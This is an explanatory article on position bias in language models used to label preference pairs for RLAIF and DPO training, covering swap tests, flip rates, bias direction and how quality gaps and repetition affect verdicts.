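# Position bias and order-swapping when language models label preference pairs for training

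## How a language model labels a preference pair

Developers train chat models partly on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so that the model learns to favour responses like the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these comparisons. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another language model, the AI labeler, instead. Lower cost is a large part of RLAIF's appeal. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI labeling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation, and found that human evaluators had no clear preference between summaries from models trained on the two kinds of label. AI labels have not replaced human ones everywhere, and Lambert, in course slides on RLHF, calls the picture for preference data mixed because frontier laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive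 asset.

An AI labeler usually reads both responses in a single prompt, one after the other. Position bias is its tendency to favour the response in a particular position, regardless of what that response says. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found this bias in all three language models they tested as chatbot graders, and noted that earlier research had found it in human decisions too.

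### From two responses to one training example

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the task of summarising Reddit posts. The policy, meaning the language model under training, generates two summaries of a post, which differ because it samples its words with some randomness. A program then inserts the post and both summaries into a fixed template. The template begins with definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and instructs the labeler to output 1 or 2. The post comes next, followed by two slots for the summaries, labeled "Summary 1" and "Summary 2", and the template ends with "Preferred Summary=". The content of the summaries does not determine which one goes into slot 1.

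The labeler's answer for one pair in one order is its verdict, and there are two common ways to read it. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so a program can look up the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", written $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, without having the model write anything. Lee and colleagues, whose method Guo and colleagues adopted, turn these into a preference with the softmax function:

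$$P(\text{slot 1}) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

The result is a soft verdict, for example 0.6 for slot 1 and 0.4 for slot 2. Picking the slot with the higher probability gives a hard verdict, in this case slot 1. Lee and colleagues kept the soft form because it carries more information. When they wanted the labeler to reason first, they had it write its thoughts on the two candidates, appended that text to the prompt, and then read the probabilities.

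The other way is to have the labeler write out its verdict, which a program then finds in the text. Zheng and colleagues prompt the model for a short explanation followed by a letter in double brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. This method does not need access to the model's probabilities, but it yields only hard verdicts, and the program sometimes cannot parse the output. The same prompt also instructs the model to avoid position bias, but GPT-4 still showed it. Given two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, it called whichever came first the more detailed one.

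Once the program has a verdict, it stores the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. Unless somebody logs the order separately, nobody can tell from the dataset which response appeared first in the labeler's input.

### What training does with the pair

A reward model learns from such pairs to give any single response a score, $r(x,y)$. It is usually assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of $y_w$ beating $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which raises the score of the preferred response relative to the other. With soft verdicts, Lee and colleagues instead fit the reward model to the stated probabilities, so a pair labeled 0.6 to 0.4 needs only a small difference in score. Reinforcement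 learning then adjusts the policy towards responses with high scores. Because the reward model scores one response at a time, the labeler's position bias can enter it only through the labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pair directly. It gives each response an implicit reward,

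$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The implicit reward is positive if the policy has become more likely than the frozen copy to produce that response. For one pair the loss is

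$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\bigr)$$

A training step raises the probability of the winner $y_w$ and lowers that of the loser $y_l$. The DPO loss takes only a winner and a loser, so soft verdicts of 0.51 and 0.99 yield the same training example.

In DPO, a wrong label can affect training more than a correct one, because the gradient step grows with the policy's disagreement with the label. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient carries a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$, where $y_w$ is the response labeled better and $y_l$ is the other. Suppose the policy already rates the better response 2 units above the worse one. A correct label gets a weight of about 0.12, because there is little left to learn, while a reversed label on the same pair gets 0.88, roughly seven times as much. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) designed *PLC-DPO* to address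 this weakness. Standard DPO treats every label as reliable, so it trains the policy directly on the error when a pair is reversed or has no real winner.

Pipelines also differ in when the labeler compares the responses. DPO in its original form assumes a fixed dataset labeled before training starts, so a developer can count inconsistencies, relabel or drop pairs, and reuse the remaining data for several training runs. In online labeling, the policy generates two responses at each training step, the labeler compares them, and the policy is updated using the result. Any check on the labeler then has to run inside the training loop, and labeling each pair again in the other order doubles the number of labeler calls at every step. Guo and colleagues did this anyway. In their summarization test, human raters preferred the online DPO policy to the offline one in 64% of comparisons and the offline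 one in 8%. However, the offline policy had learned from human labels collected earlier, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of label timing from that of label source. RLAIF with a reward model falls between the two approaches. The AI labeler labels a fixed set of pairs, and the reward model trained on them scores new responses during reinforcement learning.

### The swap test and its four outcomes

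The swap test shows whether order affected a verdict. The model labels the same pair twice, with the two responses in reverse order the second time. If it must choose one response each time, there are four possible results.

| Outcome | Verdict with A in slot 1 and B in slot 2 | Verdict with B in slot 1 and A in slot 2 | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A wins twice | slot 1 | slot 2 | no |
| Response B wins twice | slot 2 | slot 1 | no |
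| Slot 1 wins twice | slot 1 (response A) | slot 1 (response B) | yes |
| Slot 2 wins twice | slot 2 (response B) | slot 2 (response A) | yes |

A flip is a swap test in which the labeler chooses different responses in the two orders. If $s_1$ is the share of pairs on which the labeler chooses slot 1 in both orders, and $s_2$ is the share on which it chooses slot 2 in both, then the flip rate is $s_1 + s_2$. The difference $s_1 - s_2$ gives the direction of the bias, and is positive when the labeler favors the response it reads first.

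Both quantities have other names. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists "position consistency" (one minus the flip rate), "conflict rate" (the flip rate itself) and "preference fairness" (which concerns direction). If a labeler can also declare a tie, there are more than four possible outcomes, and researchers have to decide whether a win in one order and a tie in the other counts as inconsistent.

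Repeating the same prompt can't replace swapping the order of the responses, because a model that always picks the first response will give the same answer every time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of language models as judges, found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge, 0.992, but was also among the most position-biased.

### Flip rate and direction are separate quantities

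Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model and found similar flip rates, 18% for the large model and 21% for the small one. But the large model chose slot 1 in 94% of its flips, while the small model chose slot 2 in 91% of its flips. In the table's terms, $s_1$ was about 17% and $s_2$ about 1% for the large model, compared with about 2% and 19% for the small one. The directions are therefore +16 and −17 percentage points.

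A labeler can also have a high flip rate with no direction. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) consider a labeler that ignores slots but is unsure about content. If it picks the response it tends to prefer with probability $p$, independently in each order, it picks that response in one order but not the other with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.7$, it flips on 42% of pairs. The flips divide evenly, with 21% of pairs going to slot 1 and 21% to slot 2, so the direction is zero.

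A labeler that ignores content can still pass the swap test by luck. Suppose it picks slot 1 with probability $q$, independently in each order. Its preference flips when it picks the same slot both times, which happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. At $q = 0.7$, that is 58% of pairs (49% for slot 1 and 9% for slot 2). On the other 42%, it picks the same response both times and passes the test.

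The two formulas give a rough way to distinguish position bias from uncertainty about content. The expression $2p(1-p)$ never exceeds one half, even if $p$ varies from pair to pair. A flip rate above 50% therefore rules out simple uncertainty about content, as Awuni and colleagues point out. Below 50%, the flip rate alone can't distinguish the two, but the direction of the flips can help. Uncertainty about content fills the two flip cells equally, so a clear imbalance between them is evidence of a preference for a slot.

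A direction near zero is harder to interpret, because a labeler may favour slot 1 on some questions and slot 2 on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured slot 1 on 17 of 29 questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but 24 of the 29 questions individually showed a significant position effect. Partial cancellation is also common. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on machine-written summaries in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose slot 1 in both orders on 38 pairs and slot 2 in both orders on 68, whereas the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1 and 794.

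A single summary number can hide how often a labeler's verdict flips when the order is swapped. The most obvious such number is the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that go to slot 1. A pair on which the same response wins twice contributes one verdict to each slot, so only flips can move that share away from one half. The share equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 - s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the fractions of pairs on which slot 1 and slot 2, respectively, win in both orders. It measures the direction of the bias but does not count flips that cancel. A labeler with $s_1 = 10\%$ and $s_2 = 0$ and one with $s_1 = 30\%$ and $s_2 = 20\%$ both get 55%, although the second flips five times as often.

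Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove the general version for multiple-choice questions with any number of options. If every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's choices across positions equals its flip rate multiplied by a "positional skew", which measures how unevenly its answers to the questions that flip are spread across positions. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, while the skew followed each model's built-in preference for particular answer letters.

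### Why training differs from benchmarking

Much of the research on position bias comes from benchmarking, where a language model compares two systems' outputs over many prompts and the researcher reports a win rate. Errors in single verdicts can cancel out in the win rate. If each system's response appears first half the time, a preference for the first response helps both systems equally, which pulls the win rate towards 50% but does not change which system is ahead. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues considered random ordering good enough at a large scale.

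Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, show that a model can agree weakly with people on individual pairs but closely on which systems are better. They had five current models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. The models picked the same winner, or declared a tie, in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with individual votes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet it agreed with the voters on which system was better in 22 of the 23 match-ups where the votes were decisive. Some of the weak agreement must come from the voters, since each comparison had only one user's vote. Averaging does not reduce errors tied to the response rather than its position. For example, GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured systems from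 one company, and its ranking of the nine systems barely resembled the human one.

Each verdict in a training set enters the loss as a separate example, often the only one for its prompt, rather than being averaged into a win rate. If the judge picks slot 1 in both orders, a label taken from one order records only which response came first. Such a flip does not necessarily damage the policy, because updates from wrong labels and right ones partly offset each other. But this offsetting happens across different prompts and responses, and it weakens the signal from good labels. The flip rate therefore matters for a training set even when the judge favors neither slot overall, whereas a benchmark can tolerate a high flip rate if the flips cancel.

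*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score responses against a rubric, varying the order of the rubric's entries rather than the order of the responses. It reports that GPT-OSS-120B had the least position bias on average of the judges tested, but that its top-ranked response still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. The effect can be larger when a labeler ranks a whole list of responses and the pipeline keeps two of them, one as preferred and one as rejected. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) found that with off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B, two orderings of the same list led to a different training pair between 76% and 93% of the time, depending on the dataset.

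## How often verdicts flip when the order is swapped

Published flip rates for off-the-shelf labelers range from 5% to more than 80%. Both extremes come from one experiment in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023). Flip rates vary partly because order affects some labelers more than others, but they also depend on the pairs, whether the labeler may declare a tie, and what the researchers count as a flip. A flip rate therefore means little without those details.

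### How ties change the count

If the labeler has to pick a response, a flip means it picked the same slot in both orders. Allowing ties raises the number of possible results from four to nine, of which only three are consistent: A wins twice, B wins twice, or both verdicts are ties. Wang and colleagues count the other six as flips, and later researchers have mostly done the same. A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore adds as much to the flip rate as a complete reversal, even though the two verdicts don't favor different responses.

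The tie option also raises the flip rate that uncertainty alone can produce. Suppose a labeler ignores slots but is unsure about content. On a given pair it picks A, B or a tie with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_T$, independently in each order, so that

$$P(\text{flip}) = 1 - (p_A^2 + p_B^2 + p_T^2)$$

Even when order has no effect, a labeler's verdict can flip because of randomness in its answers. If the labeler can declare ties, the chance of such a flip is at most two thirds, which occurs when the three results are equally likely. If it must choose one of the responses, the maximum is one half. A flip rate of 60% therefore shows that order affects a labeler that has to choose, but not necessarily one that can declare ties.

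### Early measurements

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare two chatbots' answers to each of the 80 questions in the Vicuna benchmark. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, with equal scores counting as a tie, and the prompt told them not to let the order affect their judgment. One answer always came from Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model. When the other came from ChatGPT, swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions (46.3%) and ChatGPT's on 66 (82.5%). When the other came from Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, swapping changed GPT-4's verdict on 4 questions (5.0%) and ChatGPT's on 42 (52.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the wider quality gap explains the drop.

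ChatGPT's 82.5% is above the two-thirds limit, so uncertainty about content can't explain it. GPT-4's 46.3% is harder to interpret, and with only 80 questions it has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Win rates can also hide flips. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna-13B to Alpaca-13B on 92.5% of questions in each order, even though its verdict changed on four questions.

The PaLM 2 figures given earlier, 18% for the large model and 21% for the small one, come from actual labeling work in which the models compared pairs of Reddit summaries, wrote out their reasoning and then had to choose one. Lee and colleagues also tested the smallest version, PaLM 2 XS, which they used in one experiment to label training data. It flipped on 56% of pairs, and in 99% of those flips it chose the second slot both times. The test set held between 3,000 and 4,000 pairs, limited to those on which a human annotator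 expressed a strong preference. Such pairs are probably easier than average, so all three models may flip more often on unfiltered data.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) later made a much larger comparison in *Judging the Judges*, collecting over 150,000 verdicts from 15 labelers. Part of it used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. Each labeler compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's answers and had to choose one from each of the 2,400 pairs. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest flip rate, 18%. GPT-4o flipped on 24% of pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 38%, and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 43%.

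The other part used DevBench, a benchmark of software-development tasks, with 1,120 pairs per labeler and a tie option. GPT-4's flip rate was nearly unchanged at 17%, but Claude 3 Haiku's rose to 77% and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 20% to 11%. For some labelers, the flip rate on one task does not reliably predict the rate on another.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether the flips were just noise. They sent a sample of the prompts three times in the same order, at a temperature of 1, which lets a model's output vary from run to run. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave practically the same verdict every time, so noise explains almost none of its 24% flip rate. GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96%, so noise could explain part of their 18% flip rates.

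### Pairs written by a single model

Training pairs often come from a single policy and tend to be closer in quality than benchmark pairs, which mostly come from different models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a test set for each situation. For each set, they collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the labeler compare every pair of answers to the same question in both orders (9,750 pairs). Six models of clearly different ability each wrote one answer per question for the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six for the hard set. The labeler could declare a tie, and a tie in only one order counted as a flip.

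The table gives the flip rates of 11 of the 13 models that Feng and colleagues tested on both sets.

| Labeler | Easy set (six models' answers) | Hard set (one model's answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
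| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Most models flipped about three times as often on the hard set. The right-hand column is the better guide for labeling training pairs sampled from one policy, and even the best labeler in it flipped on a quarter of the pairs.

These rates include some random variation, because the models ran at their default temperatures. Feng and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with two of the Qwen3 models and got almost identical averages. The averages are therefore trustworthy, but individual verdicts could still have changed from run to run. The flip rate also varied with the kind of question. On the hard set, GPT-5-Chat flipped on 29% of mathematics pairs and 57% of pairs testing precise instruction-following.

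Several small open models did much worse. Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 81.5% of the hard pairs and Mistral 7B on 76.5%. In a separate sample of 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B flipped on 76.2%, compared with 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The three rates above two thirds are too high to result from uncertainty about content alone, even with ties allowed. Uncertainty could in principle produce most of the rates in the table, and Feng and colleagues don't report the direction of the flips, which would help to distinguish uncertainty from position bias.

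### Newer models

*LLMAdBench*, a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers by Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), includes swap tests of eight more recent models. Both responses in a pair contain the same answer and advertisement, but the advertisement appears in a different place: before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. The 258 conversations and six pairs of positions produce 1,548 pairs, each in one version that marks the advertisement as sponsored and one that does not. The models answered six questions about every pair, including which response they preferred overall, and could answer each with a tie.

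The eight models had a mean flip rate of 31.4% across the questions and both versions. Grok 4.1 had the lowest rate, 24.4%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 24.5%. The rate was 27.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest, about 44%.

The flip rate depended heavily on the question. With the advertisement marked as sponsored, GPT-5.4 flipped on 13% of pairs when choosing the better response overall, but on 52% when choosing which advertisement it would be more likely to click. It answered both questions about the same two texts in the same output. A developer who changes the criterion in a labeler's prompt therefore needs to measure the flip rate again.

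Ad placement is also an unusually hard case because the two responses are nearly identical. The prompt instructed the models to declare a tie whenever the difference was minor or unclear, and a tie declared in only one order counted as a flip. The five current models in Han and Kim's comparison, which judged answers from different systems, flipped less often. For a strong recent labeler, a flip rate of roughly 10% to 20% seems realistic on answers from different systems, and 25% or more when the responses are very similar.

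### Which slot labelers favour

A developer who labels each pair only once can't count flips, but can estimate the direction of the bias if the order is random. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) report such estimates in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They combined 27,734 pairs from three human preference datasets, removed prompts that had an objectively correct answer, and had three models choose a response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response in 61.2% of pairs, GPT-5.1 in 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1%. With this many pairs, all three rates differ from 50% by a statistically significant amount.

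These shares also set a minimum for the flip rate. By the formula given earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 61.2% implies that $s_2$ exceeded $s_1$ by about 22 percentage points, so its flip rate must have been at least 22%. The minimums for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are 6% and 4%. The true flip rates could be much higher, since flips in opposite directions cancel.

Another way to measure the direction of the bias is to compare models' choices with existing human labels. For *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had eight open models label 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets, first with the response that people had preferred in slot 1 and then with it in slot 2. The models' average agreement with the human labels rose from 63.03% to 69.30%. Agreement equals the share of pairs on which the human-preferred response wins in both orders, plus $s_1$ in the first arrangement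 or $s_2$ in the second. The difference is $s_2 - s_1$, so on average the models leaned towards the second slot by about 6 points.

That average combines very different results across tasks. Moving the preferred response to slot 2 raised average agreement from 57% to 76% on Reddit summaries and from 66% to 70% on helpfulness, but lowered it from 68% to 59% on harmlessness. The harmlessness prompt describes the task as choosing the more harmful response, so naming slot 2 too often would count against the second response there and in its favour on the other two tasks. The same bias may therefore explain the reversal. The summary results also show that if a test always puts the better response in the same slot, the choice of slot could change a labeler's measured accuracy by almost 20 points.

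The same model's position bias can differ between studies. When Wang and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B's answers with ChatGPT's, GPT-4 as judge clearly favored the first slot, picking Vicuna-13B 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. ChatGPT as judge strongly favored the second slot, with corresponding rates of 2.5% and 82.5%. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 had almost no overall preference for either slot on MT-Bench and a slight preference for the first on DevBench. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in Wang and colleagues' experiment, was close to balanced on both. The studies used different prompts, tasks and model versions, so these results don't show which difference matters most. A correction based on the direction of the bias in one setting could therefore make the labels worse in another.

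Claude models come closest to a consistent bias, usually toward the second slot. All three Claude 3 models favoured the second slot on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured it on DevBench but was balanced on MT-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured the second slot in Wedgwood and colleagues' test. The direction of bias differs between developers. When Ai and colleagues estimated the effect of order on overall preference, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first response and most of the other models favoured the second. GPT-5.4 showed no clear direction but still flipped on 13% to 23% of the same comparisons.

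### Model size and generation

Larger models in a family usually flip less often. The difference is clearest in PaLM 2, where the smallest version flipped about three times as often as the largest. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 405B flipped on 23% of MT-Bench pairs and 21% of DevBench pairs, compared with 31% and 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 8B model also failed to give a usable verdict on a quarter of the MT-Bench prompts. Claude 3 Opus, the top model of its generation, flipped on 30% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 41% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 43% for Claude 3 Haiku.

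Larger models don't always flip less often. On Feng and colleagues' hard set, Qwen2.5-7B flipped more often than Qwen2.5-3B (81.5% against 68.7%). Qwen3-30B also flipped more often than Qwen3-4B, which is less surprising because this version of Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. On MT-Bench, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped on 38% of pairs and the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash on 33%.

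Larger models aren't reliably less biased towards one position, either. In He and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries, the larger model in each of the four families had the bigger gap between the two orders in how often it agreed with the human label. The gap was largest for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which agreed on 27.5% of pairs when the preferred summary came first and on 93.8% when it came second, so its verdict must have changed on at least 66% of pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version had a gap of only 10 points, but it could still have flipped often if its flips went in both directions, so these figures don't show which of the two flipped more.

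Newer models do not consistently flip less often. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 flipped on 18% of comparisons, while its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o flipped on 25% and 24%. On the hard set, DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly improved on DeepSeek-V3, at 46.0% against 46.7%. Comparing rates across studies is a poor way to look for a trend. GPT-5-Chat's 43.6% on the hard set is far above GPT-4's 18% on MT-Bench, but the hard pairs were more alike and the labeler could declare ties. The newer studies do show that the problem persists, since each of the eight models Ai and colleagues tested flipped on at least 24% of comparisons on average.

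### Comparison with human annotators

Flip rates are harder to measure for people, because someone who sees the same two responses twice may remember the first decision. Feng and colleagues avoided this by giving the two orders to different people. Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions sampled from the easy and hard sets, and their verdicts differed between the two orders on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Seven of the 13 models had lower flip rates than the students on the easy set, and three did on the hard set.

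These figures don't show that those models are less sensitive to order than people are, because the human figure includes ordinary disagreement between two annotators, whereas each model's figure compares the model with itself. If two people ignore order and each independently picks the better response 80% of the time, they will disagree on $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of pairs, close to the rate on the hard set. The human results are therefore compatible with either no position bias or a substantial one.

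Wedgwood and colleagues assigned the responses to slots at random after the human labels already existed. The human annotators preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, but a share close to 50% was bound to result, however much the order they originally saw had influenced them. All three models preferred the second response more often, but this difference doesn't show that the annotators had less position bias than the models.

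## What makes a verdict depend on order

### The quality gap

Verdicts flip most often when the two responses are about equally good. Wang and colleagues grouped GPT-4's verdicts by the difference between its scores for the two responses. Swapping the order often changed the verdict when the scores were within one point on the ten-point scale, but verdicts were fairly stable when the scores differed by three points or more. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on MT-Bench, where they measured the quality gap by how far one model's win rate against the other was from 50%.

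The result is partly circular because both measures come from the labelers themselves. Shi and colleagues counted a flip as half a win for each side, so a match-up with many flips looks close. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, took the gap from human ratings instead. They used 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for readability (the CLEAR dataset) and 200 student essays with human grades (ASAP 2.0). Six models compared the texts in both orders. The table gives flip rates for the quarter of pairs with the smallest human gap and the quarter with the largest, along with the share of all flips that favored slot 1.

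| Labeler | CLEAR: close | CLEAR: far | CLEAR: flips to slot 1 | ASAP: close | ASAP: far | ASAP: flips to slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 61% | 26% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 97% | 38% | 16% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 8% | 89% | 35% | 6% | 2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% | 3% | 89% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 100% | 81% | 47% | 100% |
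| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 4% | 99% | 22% | 5% | 86% |

Swapping the order of the two responses changed every model's verdicts less often when the responses were far apart in quality than when they were close. In seven of the twelve cases, the rate of changed verdicts was less than a third of the rate for close pairs. The quality gap therefore has a large effect on whether a verdict depends on order.

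The labeler also has to be able to detect the difference in quality. *J4R* (2025) compared 11 labelers on three general benchmarks and on JudgeBench, which tests the judging of reasoning. Consistency fell as the tasks became harder, and on JudgeBench it was close to what guessing would produce. A correct proof is much better than an incorrect one, but a labeler that can't follow either will judge them as close in quality.

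### Whether a well-calibrated labeler would flip as often

Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs are weak evidence against a labeler. In the Bradley–Terry model they use, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by exactly $|\Delta|$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in strength between the two texts. When $\Delta$ is near zero, either verdict fits the model about equally well, so a reversal barely affects the resulting ranking. A reversal is strong evidence of error when $|\Delta|$ is large, but an overall flip rate gives both kinds of pair the same weight.

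Their data support this for rankings. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the model's ranking matched the human one. The correlation for close pairs was only 0.25, although twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The pattern of flips provides a further test of the argument. A labeler that is only unsure about content, and picks the stronger text with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, flips on 50% of pairs at $\Delta = 0$, on 39% at $\Delta = 1$ and on 9% at $\Delta = 3$. Its flips should also divide evenly between choosing slot 1 in both orders and choosing slot 2 in both orders. Gemma 3 4B exceeds the 50% limit on both datasets, and nearly every model in the table divides its flips unevenly. GPT-5.4-nano on CLEAR comes closest to an even split, with 61% of flips going to slot 1. GPT-5.4-mini's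 flips went almost entirely to slot 1 on one dataset and to slot 2 on the other. *BayesJudge* reports a similar imbalance for GPT-4o-mini, which chose slot 2 in both orders on 273 pairs of summaries and slot 1 on 27.

A small addition to the model accounts for both findings. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking models from AI verdicts, adds a position effect to Bradley–Terry for each labeler. In its simplest form,

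$$P(\text{slot 1 wins}) = \sigma(\Delta + b)$$

where $\Delta$ is now the advantage of the response in slot 1 and $b$ is the labeler's preference for that slot. If the two verdicts are independent, the ratio of slot-1 flips to slot-2 flips is $e^{2b}$, whatever the quality gap. With $b = 1$, the labeler flips on 61% of pairs at $\Delta = 0$ and on 13% at $\Delta = 3$, but 88% of the flips go to slot 1 in both cases. The quality gap controls how many flips there are, and the slot preference controls how they divide. By this formula, GPT-5.4-mini's 97% on CLEAR corresponds to a $b$ of about 1.7. With two equally good texts, it would pick the first about 85% of the time.

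A labeler can be rightly unsure about a close pair and still choose in a biased way. Brocai and Becker say their results don't show that the bias is harmless. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places. Across the range of biases tested, most of the changed verdicts were ones the model had been unsure of, but having well-calibrated probabilities did not protect a model from bias.

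Leaving out $b$ causes the opposite mistake, in which position bias looks like an inability to judge quality. *OSCAR* describes a labeler that chose the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. A model without a position term ranked it 17th of 18 labelers in sensitivity to quality. On UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, adding a position term moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20.

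### Repeating the prompt and swapping the order

Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times in the same order, which gives the average share of a labeler's most common verdict. The gap between that share and 100%, doubled, is the rate at which a plain repetition changes the verdict, and it can be compared with a flip rate. If a labeler picks slot 1 on a given prompt with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Three runs split two to one with probability $3p(1-p)$, and each split lowers the share from 1 to 2/3, so the average share is $1 - p(1-p)$, and its gap from 100% is half the probability that two runs disagree.

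| Labeler | Share of most common verdict | Implied change on repetition | Flip rate on swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | about 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | about 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 8% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95% | 10% | 30% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 20% | 24% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89% | 22% | 43% |

Order explains nearly all of the flips by Gemini 1.5 Flash and well over half of those by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Chance could account for most of the flips by o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Shi and colleagues repeated only 192 MT-Bench prompts per labeler, so the third column is approximate.

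Lukassen and colleagues measure position bias by subtracting the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is repeated from the share that change when the two responses are swapped. They call the result the excess. Their 439 test pairs came from public datasets made for DPO, so they resemble real training data. The excess was 37 and 21 percentage points for two labelers from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. For five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was between 1 and 6 points. This is the best evidence so far that recent models depend less on order. However, the two responses in a DPO pair can differ clearly in quality, and the excess leaves out flips due to chance, which also make labels unreliable.

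Not every study with repeated trials separates chance from position bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran each comparison 50 times and found that 13.6% of verdicts, on average, went against the majority for that question. It drew the order at random in each trial, so this figure includes both effects. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the model's choice of words, cut the figure from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remainder to small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers. Position bias could also contribute, since a perfectly repeatable labeler that always picks the response in the same position would split its verdicts about evenly when the order is random.

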